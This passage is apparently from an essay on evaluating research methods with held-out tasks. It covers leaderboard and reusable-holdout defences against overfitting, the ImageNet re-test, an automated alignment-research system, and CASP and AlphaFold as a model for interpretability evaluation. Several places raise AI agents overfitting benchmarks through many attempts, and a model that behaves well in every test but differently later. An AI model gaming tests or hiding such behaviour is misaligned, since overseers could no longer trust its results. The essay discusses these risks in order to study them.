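The simplest remedy is to keep making new tasks. This takes a lot of computation when each answer requires brute force, and the new tasks have to differ in kind from the old ones. Another is to tell the researcher less. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. This limits how much a researcher can learn from repeated submissions, but it also hides small, real improvements.

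In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a way to reuse held-out data more safely. A program compares a method's score on the practice data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only the practice score. Otherwise, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. In theory, the number of questions researchers can safely answer with n examples then grows roughly with n² instead of n. But the scores become less precise, and with only eight tasks, the noise needed to protect them would probably hide the difference between a good method and a bad one.

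Reusing a test sometimes does less damage in practice than in theory. For years, researchers had reused the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues gathered new test images by the same procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but models that did better on the old images also tended to do better on the new ones. They concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been reused. This is encouraging, but the models came from people who tried far fewer variants than an AI agent could, and few of the models were trained directly on their test scores.

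AI systems already do research by keeping what improves a score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a system in which Claude searched the literature for methods of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour, trained models with those methods and kept the ones that worked. The system improved the results on all ten benchmarks without reducing the models' general capabilities. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German trade magazine digital-magazin.de, points out that success on ten defined tests doesn't show that the models will behave well outside them.

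### What protein-structure prediction had to work with

Biologists have made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by grading methods on unseen cases. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long wanted to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested such predictions every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. Every round uses new proteins, so teams can't tailor their methods to the test through repeated attempts.

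The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain a prediction puts in nearly the right place. For the hardest proteins, the best teams typically scored around 40 in 2016. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came close to 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins in that round was about 92, which is close to the accuracy of many experiments. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

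None of these predictions comes with a proof. Biologists use them because the method has a good record on unseen proteins and estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. A skilled experimenter can also sometimes check a prediction. Andrei Lupas's group in Tübingen had spent about ten years trying to work out a protein's structure from X-ray measurements. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, they did it in half an hour, and the prediction fitted the measurements.

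AlphaFold 2's training and grading both depended on experiments. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades, and other laboratories supplied the answers for the competition. These answers didn't depend on anyone's predictions, and biologists already agreed on what a structure was.

Experiments on a protein can take years, whereas an interpretability researcher can change an activation and see the exact effect on the output in seconds. Researchers could therefore write an unlimited number of new questions about what a network will do after a given change. But no instrument reveals the correct explanation of a network as X-rays reveal a protein's shape. The closest substitute is to plant a known answer in a network, and agents that recover planted answers can still fail on a network that nobody designed.

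AlphaFold 2 also predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. The shape is often all a drug designer needs. A method that scored best on held-out tasks might predict what a network will do without helping people explain why. Those predictions would be enough to choose training examples, or to estimate how well a model could perform with a better prompt. They would be less useful for deciding whether something in a model that behaves well in every test would make it behave differently later.
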